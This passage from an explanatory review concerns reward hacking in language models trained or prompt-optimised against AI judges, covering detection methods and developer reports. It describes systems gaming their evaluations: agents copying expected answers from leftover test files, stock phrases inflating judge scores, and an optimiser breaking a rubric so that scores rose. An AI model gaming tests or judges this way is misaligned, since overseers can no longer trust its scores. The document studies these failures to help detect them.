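A developer who can't predict an exploit may still spot it in the records of a training run. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to do this. It reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall rewards from each step, but not the clean scores or any information about the added bias. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how common the change is at different steps, and narrows down when it began.

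In the six runs with reward hacking, the agent's estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format bias, which the agent dated to step 383 instead of 301. That bias spread so gradually that its onset could fall anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on which of the researchers' thresholds was used. The average error for the other five runs was about 8 steps. A general-purpose coding agent using the same language model was off by an average of 33 steps, and a simpler monitor that read a few answers from each of 16 fixed steps missed three of the six cases. The specialised agent cost about five cents per run.

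These results come from favourable conditions. Each run had a single bias that left visible traces in the text, and the agent read the complete log after training ended. During a live run, it would have no late answers to compare with the early ones. The reported results also cover only runs where hacking occurred, so they don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that a developer can check during training without another judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If the two probabilities move closer together, the policy is learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. When they stop converging, real progress has probably stopped too.

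In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's rubric score peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own scores were still rising at or near the end, so they couldn't be used to spot the peak. But the measure can't detect a fault in the rubric itself. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the measure kept improving to the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

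## Reports from systems trained on AI ratings

Developers of released models rarely publish training logs that outsiders could search for exploits, but some of their technical reports describe the judge, the tasks it rated and the precautions the developers took.

### Judges behind released models

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 partly on the model's own ratings. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, K2 wrote several answers and then, acting as a critic, compared them in pairs against written rubrics. The judge was therefore as large as the policy. During training, Moonshot kept updating the critic with the policy's latest answers to problems that a program could check, which should help the critic keep up as the policy changes.

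The rubrics also forbade opening with praise for the user and explaining why the answer was a good one. The second rule targets the kind of self-praise that did the most damage in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment with planted biases. Moonshot acknowledged that the trained model may sound more certain than it should because the rules also discouraged hedging.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes using judges for coding, search and document creation as well as conversation. The judges' scores supplement verifiable rewards and cover qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot does not give the judges' size. To discourage reward hacking, it used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task. This should help against exploits that depend on the wording of one rubric, but not against flaws that the judge model misses under every rubric.

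According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used a model from the previous generation, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score some of the new models' answers. This judge had 72 billion parameters, fewer than the largest Qwen3 model's 235 billion but more than the 22 billion that model uses for each token. The judge had a reference answer for every prompt it scored, so it only had to compare two texts. For requests without a reference answer, Alibaba used a reward model trained on human preferences.

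The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar division. DeepSeek built a reward model from early versions of the policy. The reward model compared answers with a reference where one existed and rated creative writing without one. Its training data included the reasoning behind each rating as well as the rating. DeepSeek thought including the reasoning would reduce reward hacking on some tasks.

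All three developers treated reward hacking as a risk, but their descriptions of the judges include no measurements of how often it happened or how well the precautions worked. Alibaba and DeepSeek preferred rewards computed by a program where possible, because they considered them hard for a policy to exploit.

### An Indian-language model trained with a judge

The Indian company Gnani.AI has published a much more detailed account. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe a model for English and eight Indian languages, and several unreleased experimental versions. They trained one of these with a judge, starting from a version already trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

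The policy had 31.8 billion parameters, with 3.3 billion active for each token. The judge was of similar size, with 26 billion parameters and about 4 billion active. The researchers had trained the judge on pairs of answers, most of them in Indian languages and labelled by Google's Gemini Flash. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better answer, this judge scored 90.8, compared with 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. The researchers had not checked their judge against the preferences of people who speak the Indian languages.

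For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, which the training program arranged in a ring. The judge compared each answer with its two neighbours, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appeared first in one comparison and second in the other, so a preference for one position cancelled out. The judge had to rank one answer above the other every time, which prevented groups that produced no update. But a forced choice between two equally good answers still produces an update, and its direction may be arbitrary.

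After only 20 training steps, the policy had changed a great deal:

| Task | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +13.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 |
| General knowledge in Indian languages (IndicMMLU-Pro) | +6.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | +5.8 |
| Following instructions in Indian languages | +4.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (four benchmarks) | −24 to −38 |
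| Translation (FLORES-IN) | −17 |

The gains were measured on benchmarks scored with answer keys or tests, so they can't be the result of output that merely persuades a judge. But 20 steps of training on the judge's ratings may not have added much programming ability. The policy left fewer answers empty or unfinished on most of the benchmarks, and the previous training stage had lowered its programming scores, so some of the gain may be recovered ability. Raj and colleagues report no comparison run with random rewards.

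The lower score on finding answers in a passage was mostly due to how the replies were worded. The earlier version gave only the answer, while the judge-trained version put it in a sentence, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens. The benchmark's F1 score measures word overlap with the reference answer, so extra words lower it. For example, a reply that contains a three-word reference answer plus 12 other words has a precision of 3/15 = 0.2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.33 instead of 1. The extra words might not bother a person asking the question, but they would cause problems for a program that expects only the answer.

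The translation loss was more serious. When asked to translate into English, the policy often copied out the Indian-language text instead, and the share of replies in the Latin script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The reward included a term for consistent script, but it didn't prevent this. The term may have favoured copying if it compared the reply with the language of the prompt, though this is only a guess.

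Gnani.AI used only verifiable rewards in the reinforcement learning for its released model, and none of them required an answer in the requested language. On questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of replies in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A model can therefore stop answering in the requested language even when no judge is involved. Raj and colleagues conclude that training can't be relied on to preserve a behaviour that the reward doesn't support. The result also qualifies Alibaba's and DeepSeek's case for rewards computed by a program, because a reward that is hard to exploit can still leave out something users need.

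### Reasoning that the judge never saw

The policy wrote out private reasoning before answering. The judge saw only the final answer, so its ratings did not directly control the length of the reasoning, and that length began to drift. The researchers added a reward term to control the length and tried three designs for it.

The first design gave a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score went up.

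The two results are compatible because the bonus and the judge's rating measured different things. When the judge rated two answers equally, the one with less reasoning earned more. A policy also learns to shorten its reasoning much more easily than to improve its answers. Each update therefore favoured slightly shorter reasoning, and the next group of answers included some with even less. Nothing stopped the reasoning from shrinking to zero, because the bonus went to the shortest reasoning however short it already was. The judge's ratings would have fallen only if the answers had become visibly worse, and on the prompts it rated, they apparently had not.

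The second design rewarded reasoning close to a target length. It still cut the length by 60%, and the policy lost more than 25 points on AIME competition problems, where long reasoning matters. The third design penalised only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit. The researchers adopted it because it did not reward the policy for shortening reasoning already within the limit.

The failure came from a second reward that the developers had added, not from the judge misrating answers. The judge could not detect the damage this reward was doing, and a more accurate judge with the same information about the answers would have missed it too. A maths test with an answer key did reveal the damage in the second design.

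### A mixed reward and a repair

The researchers also tried to anchor the training by mixing in verifiable rewards. They planned for the judge to rate answers to 70% of the prompts and for programs to check answers to the other 30%, which were maths and multiple-choice problems. The training software discarded a prompt's group of 16 answers if all of them passed or all failed. This removed between 35% and 49% of the program-checked groups but none of the judged groups, so the actual mixture was about 80% judged and 20% program-checked. The researchers stopped the run after 30 steps.

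The policy almost always solved or almost always failed about 40% of the checkable problems. When it solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group get the same reward about 44% of the time, which leaves no training signal, while this almost never happens with a problem it solves half the time. These figures suggest that when training mixes checkable rewards with a judge's ratings, the judge's share of the training grows as the policy masters the checkable problems, unless the developer keeps supplying harder ones.

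A different repair worked better. The researchers had the judge-trained policy write answers and, at each token, trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the model it had started from. This recovered 81% of the losses on the six benchmarks where scores had fallen most. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three-quarters of its gains in programming and mathematics, but only a third of its gain on GPQA Diamond. It also regained its ability to translate, although the prompts contained only maths and multiple-choice questions. The repair had drawbacks, including a loss of 4.8 points on school maths in Indian languages.

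The researchers also extrapolated the policy's parameters further in the direction that training on the judge's ratings had moved them. Scores for finding answers in a passage fell even lower, which is some evidence that this training caused the original drop.

### Prompts optimised against a judge

A judge can also guide changes to a system without any model being trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such a system for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. One language model rewrote the instructions given to another, a program tested the new version on a set of cases, and the system kept the changes that scored well.

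In one set of cases, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human contract reviewers. The judge favoured certain terms, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with stock phrases full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Other failures started outside the judge:

- A fault in the software that imported human labels marked some bad clauses as acceptable. One contract lacked compulsory tax clauses, and the agent was right to flag it, but the judge followed the faulty label and marked the agent wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.
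- Some agents could read files left over from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one set, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files.
- In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable to the scoring program, which entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. That happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the system chose the broken prompt as the best.

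Wahi discovered the copied answers because one of the 47 cases was impossible to pass honestly. Its reference answer mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating.

A separate loop rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to experts' ratings. After tuning on 15 directories of code, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, which included those 15, it matched 51.9%. These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so the judge matched only 16 of the 39 new directories, or 41%.

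Some of this drop may come from the labels rather than from overfitting. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a language model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, with an average error of up to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The judge may therefore have disagreed with the engineers either less often or more often than the 41% suggests.

Rewriting the rubric four times did not help. Each new version matched between 23 and 25 of the 54 directories, and the original had matched 25. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, raised the number from 23 to 28. Wahi concludes that constraining a judge works better than advising it. The evidence is slim, since the best version matched only three more directories than the original prompt.

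Prompt optimisation differs from reinforcement learning in ways that limit the comparison. A policy in training has to find an exploit by chance, whereas a prompt optimiser can infer from the judge's verdicts what the judge rates highly, so it may find one within a few attempts. Its changes are also easier to inspect and reverse because they are ordinary text.

### Comparison with controlled experiments

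Accounts like these show that certain failures happen in practice, without a researcher planting them. They are much weaker evidence of how often the failures happen. Wahi counted 13 times in about 50 rounds of optimisation when automatic checks rejected or reversed a change, but this leaves out every bad change the checks missed. Developers also choose what to publish. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave Alibaba zero for disclosing how it acquired its training data, and a developer has even less reason to publicise a failure in a flagship product. Gnani.AI's account of its judge concerns a version it did not release.

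Causes are also hard to establish, because Gnani.AI trained its policy on the judge's ratings, a script term, a repetition term and a length term at the same time. The comparison of three length designs is the most convincing part of the account because it is the closest to a controlled experiment.

Several of the failures match ones that researchers produced deliberately. The stock phrases resemble the wording bias that Wang, Hao and colleagues added to a judge, and the faulty labels acted like the wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

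The shift away from the requested language and from bare answers matches the experiments less closely. In most of them, the policy learned to produce answers that the judge overrated. Here, the judge may have been right to prefer full sentences in conversation, and the harm came when the policy applied that preference to other tasks. The closest parallel is Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, which rewarded adding information and gave little weight to leaving things out. To catch this kind of failure, a developer has to test the model on tasks that the judge never rated.

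None of these accounts describes the most worrying result from the experiments, in which a judge accepts fluent wrong answers more and more often. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because open-ended requests seldom have a trusted measure that would reveal it. Even a stronger judge might miss it, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The accounts also contain few tests of a judge clearly weaker than its policy. Kimi K2 rated its own answers, DeepSeek built its reward model from the policy, and Gnani.AI's judge was about the same size as the policy and was trained on labels from a separate model. Alibaba used an older model as the judge but gave it the reference answers.
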